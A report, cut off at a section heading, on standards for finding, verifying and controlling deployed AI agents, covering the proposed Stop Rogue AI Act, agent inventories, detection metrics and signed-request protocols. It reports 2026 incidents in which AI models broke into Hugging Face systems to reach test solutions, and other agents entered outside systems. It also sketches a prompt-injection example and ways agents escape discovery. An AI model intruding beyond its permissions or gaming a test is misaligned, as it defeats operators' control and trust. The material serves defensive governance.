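# Standards and measurement methods for finding, verifying and controlling deployed AI agents

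## What operators need to know about their agents, and what a standard can supply

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. The tools are ordinary programs that the model can call, such as a mail client, a web browser or a payment service. Companies and public agencies now have agents running inside their networks, often without knowing how many. Employees switch them on, software makers build them into other products and vendors bring them in, according to a press release from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The release gives no figures, so it does not establish how large the problem is.

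A standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements or methods. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Standards for deployed agents are meant for operators. An operator is the organisation that runs an agent, or whose systems the agent acts on, and that is responsible for it.

### How an agent differs from a script and from a person

An office manager at a small firm might ask an AI assistant to keep the printers stocked, and give it access to the shared mailbox, the firm's accounts with two suppliers and a company card. When a message about a price rise arrives, the software passes the text to the model, which returns a request to look up the stock list. The software runs the request and passes the result back. The model next requests the other supplier's price, and then places an order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal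 agency for measurement methods and voluntary standards, wrote in February 2026 in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents can already work alone for hours, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods.

A fixed script could do part of the same job. It would follow a rule (if fewer than five cartridges remain, order ten from the first supplier), and anyone able to read the code could list every action it might take before running it. Nobody can write that list for the agent, because the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one. The text an agent reads can also change what it does. If the supplier's message contains a line asking the reader to forward the last twenty invoices to an outside address, the script will ignore it, but the agent may carry it out. Security engineers call this kind of attack prompt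 injection. Agents also have the weaknesses of ordinary software, as NIST noted when it asked industry for advice in January. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) lists hijacking, backdoors and poisoned data among the risks NIST named.

The agent does not fit the role of a human user either. An employee who ordered the cartridges would log in under her own name, work at a human pace and be available to explain the order later. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, agents act at machine speed, and often under shared or borrowed credentials, so nobody can tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. The supplier in the example sees an order from the firm's account, which looks the same whether the manager placed it, the agent placed it as intended, or the agent placed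 it because of a planted message.

The firm here is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. It has given the agent limited authority, which is called delegation. The firm and the supplier are both operators, because the agent acts on both their systems, but the supplier knows much less about the agent. Much of the difficulty in writing standards for agents comes from operators like the supplier, who did not choose the agent and cannot inspect it.

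### Find, verify, control, record

Operators have four jobs. The first is to find out which agents exist and where they run, including any that nobody has declared. The firm knows about the printer assistant because the manager set it up, but it may not know about an agent that came inside an accounting package. A standard can supply a common inventory format so that lists from different companies' scanning tools can be merged, but it cannot guarantee that the tools have found every agent.

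Verifying an agent means checking which agent is acting and who answers for it. A standard can give the supplier what it lacks by specifying what a credential contains and how a stranger can check it. This check provides no information about behaviour, so an agent with valid credentials can still order four hundred cartridges. Operators therefore also need control, which means setting limits in advance, being able to stop the agent while it runs, and being able to revoke a credential or permission so that it no longer works. A standard can define revocation orders so that every other system that accepts the credential can interpret them.

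The last job is to record what the agent did, and under whose authority, in a form the agent cannot alter. This job depends on the others. If five agents share one password, an operator cannot tell even from a complete log which of them acted. Similarly, an operator cannot revoke the access of an agent it has never found.

NIST covered much of this on 27 October 2026 in ten design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities. As Biometric Update summarises them, an operator should treat each agent as a separate identity traceable to whoever launched it, keep its access minimal and temporary, and separate what it may do from what it decides to try. NIST also concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Any standard has this limit, because agreeing on a requirement does not produce a technique for meeting it.

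### Five kinds of document and the bodies that write them

People call many things standards, and an operator who has to comply with one, or use one to decide what to buy, needs to know which kind it is. Withdrawing an agent's access is a useful example because it can appear in all five kinds.

A protocol specifies the messages that machines exchange. In 2013 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, published a protocol for withdrawing access, called OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation. A program sends a server a request that names a token, the string of characters that grants access, and the server cancels the token. A guideline, such as NIST's tenets, gives advice that an organisation can ignore without breaking a rule.

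A voluntary standard contains requirements that an organisation can claim to meet and that others can check. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems through documented processes and regular review. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard. The process for withdrawing an agent's access would belong in such a management system, though the standard does not prescribe the messages used to do this.

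A test method is narrower than any of these. In the Charpy test for steel (ISO 148-1), a laboratory rests a notched bar on two supports, strikes it with a pendulum and measures how much energy the bar absorbs. Because the procedure fixes the bar, the notch and the pendulum, different laboratories can compare their figures. A test method for revocation would first have to define its measurand, the exact quantity to measure, such as the time in seconds between the operator's order and the agent's last completed action. It would then have to fix the task, the load on the system and the clock.

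The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, once the duties for such systems apply. The Act largely leaves how to build and check that procedure to standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows a standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law.

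The international bodies ISO and IEC work through national delegations, which makes their standards widely acceptable and their procedures formal. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes specifications for the web, including one for digital credentials that a third party can verify. Industry consortia, in which companies join to agree on a specification, can proceed with fewer parties involved. NIST publishes its own guidelines and also prepares material for others. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium, which brings together outside organisations, has six task groups. One of them is for a "zero draft" on testing and evaluation, an early text that a standards body can take over and develop. NIST's February initiative on agents likewise put industry-led standards and community-run protocols first, with NIST's own research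 in support.

NIST's centre for AI has changed its name twice since the middle of 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the first change, from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Then, on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term refers to the same technology, because the order gives it the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes. The order does not require agencies to alter earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents,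 according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Anyone searching federal material on agents therefore needs to use both "AI" and "SI". This report uses "AI" from here on.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They reached test solutions in its database, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). Anthropic also reported that its agents had entered other companies' systems, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* notes. Such agents are usually called "rogue", but some researchers object that the word personifies software pursuing a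 goal that people set, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* notes. In October NIST and two federal security agencies offered the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's rules, controls or safeguards. The term excludes actions that an attacker induces by prompt injection, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. A register of the agents that Hugging Face's own staff had declared would not have contained the intruders, so the case is a poor argument for that kind of standard. It is a good argument for standards on discovery that works without the agent's cooperation and on quick ways to cut off access, either of which might have helped.

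### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Members of Congress responded with several bills aimed at different parties. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The bill generally covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Congressman Lieu. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act concerns agents that serve consumers. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) says an agent with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards should behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", which means roughly as a trustee must.

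The Stop Rogue AI Act, sponsored by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would direct NIST to publish standards, guidelines and best practices for managing AI agents. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, these would cover how to find and track every agent on an organisation's systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor agents in real time, and allow, deny or revoke their access at any moment. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) adds tamper-proof logs and ways to evaluate how secure and reliable an agent is. Such evaluations would call for test methods, but the phrase "standards, guidelines and best practices" is loose enough that NIST could probably satisfy much of the bill with guidelines alone.

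The inventory is the most concrete item, and the two accounts describe it differently. Sabin quotes a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", while the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer describes one that is "easily readable". The difference matters for the standard because a manager can use a list in plain English, but a security tool that must decide in milliseconds whether to allow a connection needs fixed fields, agreed identifiers and an indication of how current each entry is.

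NIST would have one year from enactment, which is a short time for work of this kind. The standards would then be voluntary for most organisations. Federal purchasing would put pressure on organisations to adopt them, but it is unclear how much. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer says that the bill requires agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, whereas Sabin writes that it would push contractors bidding for new work to meet the standards. NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would also add the standards to existing federal security guidance. IANS reported that Gottheimer described the plan as a driver's licence for every agent, which suggests something more compulsory.

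The bill's named supporters are two policy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, and three companies with a commercial interest in it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, praises the bill's attention to continuous visibility and runtime monitoring. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, wants open standards for knowing which agent is acting and who is behind it. Infoblox, which makes products for managing the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses, welcomes the bill's promotion of discovery standards built on that system. The companies also know the technology, and Infoblox reasonably warns against locking agencies into proprietary platforms. But choosing the domain name system as the foundation would favour firms already in that business, and NIST would need to compare it with other designs on measured results.

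Gottheimer had earlier tried to amend the annual defence bill. His June 2026 amendment gave NIST 180 days, about half the time. Congress passes a defence bill every year, whereas a separate technology bill may never reach a vote. However, the House Rules Committee let members offer only the amendments printed in its report on this year's bill, H.R. 8800, apart from some procedural ones. The bill was still unfinished at the end of November, when lawmakers were circulating language on chip exports for the final text, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

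Accounts also disagree on when the Stop Rogue AI Act was introduced. On Thursday 3 September, Sabin reported that the two members were introducing it that day. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer dates the introduction to Wednesday 9 September. A week after that, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that their sponsors had announced but not formally introduced. Most likely, the members announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 9 September, at least by the sponsor's account. Gottheimer's press release doesn't give a bill number, which would have settled the matter. The title also seems to have changed, since Palo Alto Networks, in the same release, welcomes an "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act".

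WLRN pointed out that the House had only the week of 14 September to act before a break that lasted until after the November elections. In early December the bill is still a proposal, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats will hold both chambers and where, as Lau and colleagues report, the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. NIST's own project on agent identity does not depend on the bill. It was under way in February, months before the bill, and is due to end in a practice guide for organisations that deploy agents. Without the Act, the project would continue, but without a statutory deadline or the added influence of federal purchasing.

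## Finding the agents already running in an organisation

An operator can start an inventory of its agents without waiting for the bill. It first decides what counts as an agent, then searches each source of evidence, merges the duplicates, gives every entry an owner, and keeps the list current. Without a shared definition, teams can count different things and produce lists that nobody can merge.

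### Deciding what counts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it works in a loop where the result of each step shapes the next, as the printer assistant does. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies a similar test to programs on company laptops. A script that sends each incoming email to a model and files the summary it returns fails both tests, because its steps never change. A tool server running by itself is not an agent either, but it is worth recording as a component because an agent could connect to it later.

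The operator also has to choose what counts as one agent. Microsoft's security software for laptops counts each combination of user, device and type of agent, according to Canale and Soulis, so one coding assistant on 500 people's laptops counts as 500 agents. An operator that approves products but counts installations will see a large gap between the two figures even if nobody has broken a rule. A workable choice is to keep one record per deployment, meaning one configuration with one owner and one set of permissions. The short-lived copies that a deployment launches can stay in the activity logs.

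### Searching the sources of evidence

The identity provider, the system through which staff log in, is usually the quickest place to start. It lists OAuth grants, which let one program use an account in another without the password. Each grant names the program, the person who agreed to it and what the program may do, so the printer assistant's access to the mailbox would appear there with the manager's name. Its access to the suppliers' websites would not appear if the manager had typed in the passwords. A grant also doesn't show whether the program uses a model, and an agent that uses someone's logged-in session looks like that person.

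Network logs show which machines connect to model providers. They can reveal both home-made and commercial agents if the traffic crosses the company's network and goes to an address on the operator's list. Canale and Soulis point out that the log does not show which program opened the connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script look identical if they call the same provider. A laptop on a home connection may bypass the log, and a model running on the laptop itself sends no outside traffic. An agent can also reach its model through a relay, an intermediary server whose name does not reveal its purpose. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its pattern, and *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies particular agents from that pattern alone. The paper treats this as an attack on users' privacy,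 so an operator should consider its staff's privacy before using the method on them.

Scans of laptops and servers are good at finding agents that ship as products. Microsoft's *Local agent discovery overview* lists the agents its software supports, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop. An agent written as a script of a few dozen lines has no installer or product name, so a scan that works from a list of products will miss it. On the workstation that Canale and Soulis examined, Claude Code left traces in all six of the places they looked, from its program files to its usage history. A home-made agent with similar behaviour left traces in only two: a connection to a model provider and the command shell it used to run commands.

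Searching for agents by behaviour instead of name can mistake ordinary programs for agents. Canale and Soulis tested two rules that flag a program if it holds an internet connection open and runs commands. They wrote ordinary scripts that behaved exactly like their test agents, except that the scripts contacted a non-AI service such as a software library, and both rules flagged all of them. Their open-source tool, Agent Detector, therefore checks first for evidence that a program is communicating with a model, and only then looks at what else the program does.

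Agents that run in a provider's cloud may leave no trace on a laptop. To find them, the operator has to check the administration pages and audit logs of its cloud and software services, which can show who created an agent, when it ran and which records it opened. This works only for services that the operator administers, and some of these services log an agent's actions under the name of the user who started it. Microsoft's *Defender security for AI* covers agents built on Microsoft's platforms and on some other companies' clouds, but its capabilities vary by platform.

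Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. An agent's configuration files list the tool servers it can use, so searching them can reveal an agent that is not running at the time and give a first idea of what it can access. This search misses agents whose tools are built into the program. The files are also scattered, and the version of Agent Detector that Canale and Soulis tested reads those in a user's profile but misses servers that a developer has declared in a project folder. A listed server may also have gone unused for months.

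Purchasing records such as invoices, card statements and expense claims show who is paying for an agent, which often identifies its owner. They can reveal a service that no scanner covers, because they do not depend on where the agent runs. They miss free tools, models that staff download, and agents that a supplier has added to a product the organisation already owns.

Staff can also tell the operator which agents they use. *Shadow IT*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises a no-blame approach to unapproved technology because punishing one person makes colleagues less willing to report their own. The operator may also have a legal reason to be open with staff. An hourly scan of every laptop builds up a timeline of when each person works with an agent, and Canale and Soulis note that French employers with at least fifty staff must consult the works council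 before introducing such monitoring.

### Turning findings into an inventory

The printer assistant might turn up four times: as a mailbox grant, a program on the manager's laptop, traffic to a model provider and a monthly charge on the card. To merge the four, the operator should first match on stable identifiers such as the grant's client number, the device and the user account, and use product names only as a hint. An early version of Agent Detector reported traces of a GitHub command-line agent that was not installed, because another GitHub product had begun using the same folder. Each merged entry should therefore keep its original evidence so that someone can undo a bad match. It also helps if teams work from one list. Microsoft (2026) describes a registry that supplies the same inventory of local agents to its security and device-management products.

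Every entry then needs an owner, a named person who can explain what the agent is for and has the authority to turn it off. The person who approved the grant or the payment is a good first guess, and the user of the laptop is a weaker one. Canale and Soulis, for example, found that two desktop AI applications on their workstation had background services that ran under the system's own account, whether or not anyone was using the applications. Automatic registration creates a record quickly, but it doesn't mean that anyone has agreed to answer for the agent. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a demonstration in which software from the security company CrowdStrike found an engineer's agent and registered it without any human involvement.

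The closest existing model for a machine-readable record is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that the two main formats are SPDX, which is also an ISO/IEC standard, and CycloneDX. The schema in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) gives each component a name, version, type, licence, package address and hash (a short code that changes if the file changes). None of these fields shows who runs the software or what it is allowed to access, so five hundred copies of an agent can share one SBOM while having different owners and permissions.

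| Inventory field | Entry for the printer assistant | What existing bills of materials offer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that stays the same if the agent is renamed | Name, version and hash of the software, but not of this deployment |
| Owner | The office manager | Nothing in an ordinary component entry |
| Purpose | Keep the printers stocked | Nothing in an ordinary component entry |
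| Model and version | The provider's exact model name and the date checked | Covered by bills of materials for AI |
| Tools | Mailbox, two supplier websites, card payments | Tool names; what each tool may do needs an extension |
| Data | Shared mailbox, stock list, order history | Covered only by newer proposals for agents |
| Credentials | References to the grant, logins and card, never the secrets | Covered only by newer proposals for agents |
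| Evidence | Where found, first seen, last seen | The date of the document, not of the sighting |
| Expiry | The date when the owner must renew or retire it | Nothing in an ordinary component entry |

Several proposals would fill these gaps by extending the bill of materials. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would add the agent's starting instructions, the initial contents of its memory and the tool servers it connects to, since all of these affect what it does. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that listing a tool server as a package is not enough, because the server also gives the model descriptions of its tools and the parameters they accept, which influence which tool the model calls. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records the permissions that each of an agent's add-on skills declares. An operator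 also needs to know the permissions the agent actually has, which can be much wider if it runs under a manager's account.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) probably has the most practical design. It leaves packages and licences to the SBOM and the model's origins to an AI bill of materials, then adds a separate agent record that refers to both and lists the authority delegated to the agent. Operators could keep their existing SBOM software and detect changes in an agent's permissions by comparing two versions of its record.

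Keeping the list current means repeating the search and updating the list after events such as a new grant of access or an owner leaving the firm. Microsoft's *AI agent inventory* stores repeated snapshots of each agent, so an investigator can see what an entry looked like last month. An agent missing from one scan may only be idle, so its entry should show when it was last seen and stay on the list until someone confirms that the agent has gone. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that access for long-lived ones be justified regularly. Canale and Soulis found that addresses, folder locations and product names change monthly, so the scanner's own lists also go out of date.

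### Measuring how well discovery works

Two figures describe the accuracy of a search. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are agents, and recall is the share of agents that the search flagged. Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless programs on one workstation five times, and counted a program as flagged if it was flagged in most runs. One of the behavioural rules flagged 13 programs, of which 9 were agents, so its precision was 9/13, or 0.69, and its recall was 9/12, or 0.75.

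Agent Detector flagged all 12 agents and none of the harmless programs, but with so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to 0.74. Two of the agents appeared in only three of the five runs. The scans also ran within seconds of each agent starting, when the evidence is freshest, and the developers had corrected the tool after seeing its mistakes on the same test. In separate trials, the tool missed an agent that used an unlisted relay, one that ran for five seconds and one inside a virtual machine on the laptop.

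A third measure is the time to detection, which an operator can define as the time from an agent's first action to its appearance in the inventory. It is long for agents that work in bursts. Canale and Soulis scanned one such agent 40 times at random moments while it was working, and the tool reported it 15 times (37.5%). If each scan independently had that chance of detecting the agent, the probability of detecting it at least once in *n* scans would be 1 − 0.625ⁿ, which first passes 95% at seven scans, or seven hours of the agent's working time with hourly scans. Scans on a fixed timetable can do worse, because they may repeatedly fall in the agent's pauses. In one set of five runs, regular scans missed this agent every time, so operators should vary the timing. They should also count agents they never found, since averaging over only the detected agents understates the time to detection.

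Recall is harder to measure on a real network than on a test bench because nobody knows the true number of agents. One solution is for a team that does not run the search to plant harmless test agents, keep their number and location secret, and check how many reach the inventory and how quickly. These could safely follow the design of Canale and Soulis's synthetic agents, which run only a harmless command and contact a real model provider with an invalid key, so the provider refuses the request and no company data leaves. If an operator plants 20 agents and the search finds 14, the estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%.

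The result applies only to the kinds of agent that the operator planted. Planting twenty copies of a well-known coding assistant would probably make the search look more effective than it is. The planted set should include home-made scripts, cloud agents, agents that work in bursts and agents on laptops away from the office, with a separate result for each kind. It should also change between tests so that nobody tunes the search to it. US agencies now recommend something similar for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. Their October practices include placing decoys, called canaries, that reveal an agent outside its permitted area, and attacking the monitoring system to test it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

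### Estimating how many agents remain hidden

Another solution is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that a search of laptops finds 120 agents and a search of purchasing records finds 90, with 60 agents on both lists. The laptop search found 60 of the 90 agents in the purchasing records, or two-thirds. If those 90 are typical, it found two-thirds of all the agents, and the total is 120 divided by two-thirds, which is 180. In general, if the first search finds *n₁* agents, the second finds *n₂* and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

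*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m* = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180.

The two lists contain 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents, so about 30 are missing and the combined recall is about 83%. The usual formula, due to the statistician Douglas Chapman, accounts for chance alone and gives a 95% interval of about 161 to 198 agents in total, so the number missing could be from about 11 to 48.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Agents hidden from both searches break this assumption. If staff have also built 50 agents with free tools inside virtual machines, which the laptop scan cannot reach and which generate no invoices, the searches still find 120 and 90 agents, with 60 on both lists. The estimate is still 180, but the true total is now 230. Two independent searches would be expected to overlap by 120 × 90 / 230, or about 47 agents. The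 observed overlap is 60 because both searches tend to find the same visible agents, and a larger overlap makes the estimate smaller. Planting a few test agents in virtual machines would reveal the problem, but repeating the same two searches would not.

Other errors push the estimate up. If the operator fails to match 10 of the 60 agents that appear on both lists, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 216. False alarms on either list also inflate it. Two searches that cover different territory, such as one of laptops and one of cloud services, will have little overlap and can produce a total that is far too large. The method works best with two searches that could each find any agent but miss agents for unrelated reasons. The operator should run them at about the same time so that the population doesn't change in between.

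### What surveys and field counts report

Most of the published figures on undeclared agents come from companies that sell products to find or manage them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that 82% of survey respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* says that the security company Token Security commissioned the survey, which covered 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half of them gave both answers. Some of these respondents may be overconfident, while others may be confident because they searched and found something. The 82% is a share of organisations, so it doesn't measure how many agents each one had missed.

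Other vendor-backed surveys used different questions, so their results cannot be combined with this one's. Dataconomy reports that three-quarters of 235 senior security leaders surveyed by Cybersecurity Insiders and the identity company Saviynt had discovered unauthorised AI tools with credentials or elevated access that nobody was monitoring. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations cannot account for unsanctioned agent activity. In a survey of more than 380 professionals by Salt Labs, part of a security company, 33% had found an unauthorised, undeclared or misconfigured MCP server in the past year, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

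Field measurements don't rely on people's guesses, but they also come from vendors. Salt Labs found MCP-related infrastructure in 22% of its customers' environments in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January. These figures measure adoption and include servers that the customers had approved. CrowdStrike said that one Fortune 500 customer had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 on its machines in August. The count included ordinary coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, meaning AI in use without approval. The two numbers may also count different things. If the 300 are approved configurations and the 18,000 are installations, much of the gap could come from that difference.

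Canale and Soulis propose a more careful field study. Their detector would run silently on a pilot group's laptops for a few weeks and report only totals. The study would measure how common undeclared agents are in that group, how many are home-made, and how often the detector raises a false alarm.

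## Recognising agents across the internet

The supplier in the printer example can see only the traffic that reaches its website and whatever the agent's owner or maker publishes. It cannot scan the firm's laptops or read its card statements. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) points out that "finding an agent" can mean locating it, reading a description of it or checking who is responsible for it. No single protocol had become dominant by April.

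Agent cards, name records and registries mostly help the agent making contact, while signed requests help the site being contacted. If the supplier runs a sales agent, the firm's assistant has to find that agent and learn how to communicate with it. When the assistant arrives at the supplier's site, the supplier has to recognise it.

### Description files, name records and registries

An agent card is a description file in Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant uses one to connect to a supplier's sales agent. The assistant looks up the network address for the supplier's domain name, then requests a file named agent-card.json from a folder that websites reserve for such information. The card lists the sales agent's identity, skills and required login,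 and the assistant uses these details to connect.

A caller can find an agent's card this way only if it already knows the domain. A site with several agents can publish a catalogue that links to each card. The owner can sign a card to protect its text against alteration, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. A fraudulent seller could therefore publish a valid card.

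Other proposals put the first pointer to an agent in the domain name system (DNS). With AID, the supplier adds a short text record to its domain containing the agent's address, its protocol and, optionally, a public key. DNS-AID uses a different record type and label, so a caller written for one scheme cannot read the other's records. DNS-AID also relies on DNS's own signatures to detect forged answers. The AgentDNS draft, which proposed a single root directory for all agents, had expired by July.

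A registry collects entries from many owners so that a caller can search without knowing the domain. In the proposed Agent Directory, each entry expires unless the agent renews it. *Agent Discovery Landscape*, a survey by Jiménez, Feng and colleagues, gives an example in which one agent finds another by fetching the directory's description file and then querying the directory. The official registry for MCP tool servers checks that a publisher controls the name it registers, for example through its GitHub account or domain. None of the 15 mechanisms in the survey fully covers all five situations it considers, which range from agents bundled with an application to open search of the internet. The survey rates the Agent Directory among the broadest, though Jiménez also wrote that proposal.

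The IETF's working group on Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN) is to write a protocol for finding agents on local networks, within single organisations and between parties that already trust each other. It will consider building on the domain name system, as Infoblox would like. Its approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excludes search across the wider internet, management of agents' identities and evaluation of trust. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, complained in July that the group would solve the easy problem and had no plan for anything difficult (IETF minutes, 2026). Charles Eckel, who reviewed the charter in August, welcomed the narrow scope because other groups are already working on identity and authorisation (IETF review comments, 2026). Eckel's argument makes sense if the group is to complete its work, but Rescorla's complaint matters more for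 the supplier, because a protocol for finding published agents will not help it judge an unknown visitor.

### Following one signed request

Websites usually identify automated visitors by their internet address or by the User-Agent header, a line in which software gives its own name. Anyone can copy a User-Agent line, and the customers of a cloud provider share its addresses. The IETF set up its Web Bot Auth group to standardise something stronger, as IETF's *WG Action* explains. The group's main draft is by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, and Major works at Google. Under their design, an order from the printer assistant would go through these steps:

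1. The company that provides the assistant creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory, a small file at a reserved address on its own domain.
2. When the assistant places an order, its software assembles a short text with the supplier's domain name, the address of the provider's directory, a start and expiry time, and a code derived from the public key. It signs the text with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
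3. The supplier's site, or a service that filters traffic for it, reads the directory's address. If it has no copy of the keys, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and keeps it for later requests.
4. The site checks the signature with the key that matches the code. The request is verified if the check succeeds and invalid if it fails or the signature has expired. If the site could not get the key, the request is unverified, which may only mean that the provider's server is down.
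5. The site applies its own policy. It might let verified visitors from this provider look up prices freely, but hold any order above $500 until someone at the firm confirms it.

The identity the supplier obtains is the directory's address. If the provider signs for all its customers, every firm that uses the assistant will look the same to the supplier. The draft does not cover delegation, so the signature does not show whether the office manager approved the order, or even which firm sent it. Meunier and Major also advise against keys tied to individual people, because sites could use them to track those people.

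A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the parts of the message that the signature covers. It must cover at least the site's name and the directory's address. If it covers nothing else, anyone who observes the request can reuse the signature at the same site with a different order until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Providers can also sign the page address and a digest of the request's contents, and a supplier that takes orders should probably require both. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. A captured signature would then not work on another connection, but neither would a legitimate one forwarded by an intermediary, which the current design deliberately allows.

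According to the minutes of the group's November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), Jonathan Hoyland raised a different risk, that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address. The September draft requires sites to look up the address and the key as a pair. A site that looked up keys by code alone could credit an impostor's request to whatever address the impostor had written in it.

The draft gives providers no way to revoke a key immediately. If someone steals a private key, the provider can remove the matching public key from its directory, but sites that have stored the public key will accept it until their copies expire. That takes up to 24 hours in the draft's example directory, and the provider cannot notify the sites sooner. A provider with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at a new one. Meunier and Major accept this because the protocol is for honest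 agents whose providers want sites to recognise them.

### Where the drafts stand

None of these protocols for agents is a finished standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which is a working document that lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. The first sign of wider support is adoption by a working group, which happened for signed requests on 1 September, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The group was already late, since its specifications were due for final review by 30 April, according to the online explainer *web-bot-auth*. The explainer, a personal website and so a weak source, lists OpenAI among the companies that already sign some requests and Cloudflare among those that check them.

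| Work | Body | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | IETF, Web Bot Auth group | Group draft since 1 September 2026; lapses on 5 March 2027 unless renewed |
| Anonymous authentication of bots | IETF, individual draft | On the Web Bot Auth agenda in July 2026; lapses on 20 January 2027 unless renewed |
| Registry and description card for signers | IETF, individual draft | Revised in June 2026 |
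| Finding published agents | IETF, DAWN group | Charter approved and group active in October 2026; protocol still to come |
| DNS-AID, DN-ANR and AID name records | IETF, individual drafts | Competing proposals that DAWN may draw on |
| Agent protocols | W3C, AI Agent Protocol Community Group | Discussion only; a community group's reports are not W3C standards |
| Decentralized Identifiers, which one agent protocol uses for names | W3C | Standard since 2022, not specific to agents |

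Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds that the two bodies directly duplicate each other's work less than one might expect. Most of the overlap in the table is within the IETF.

### Central registries and distributed records

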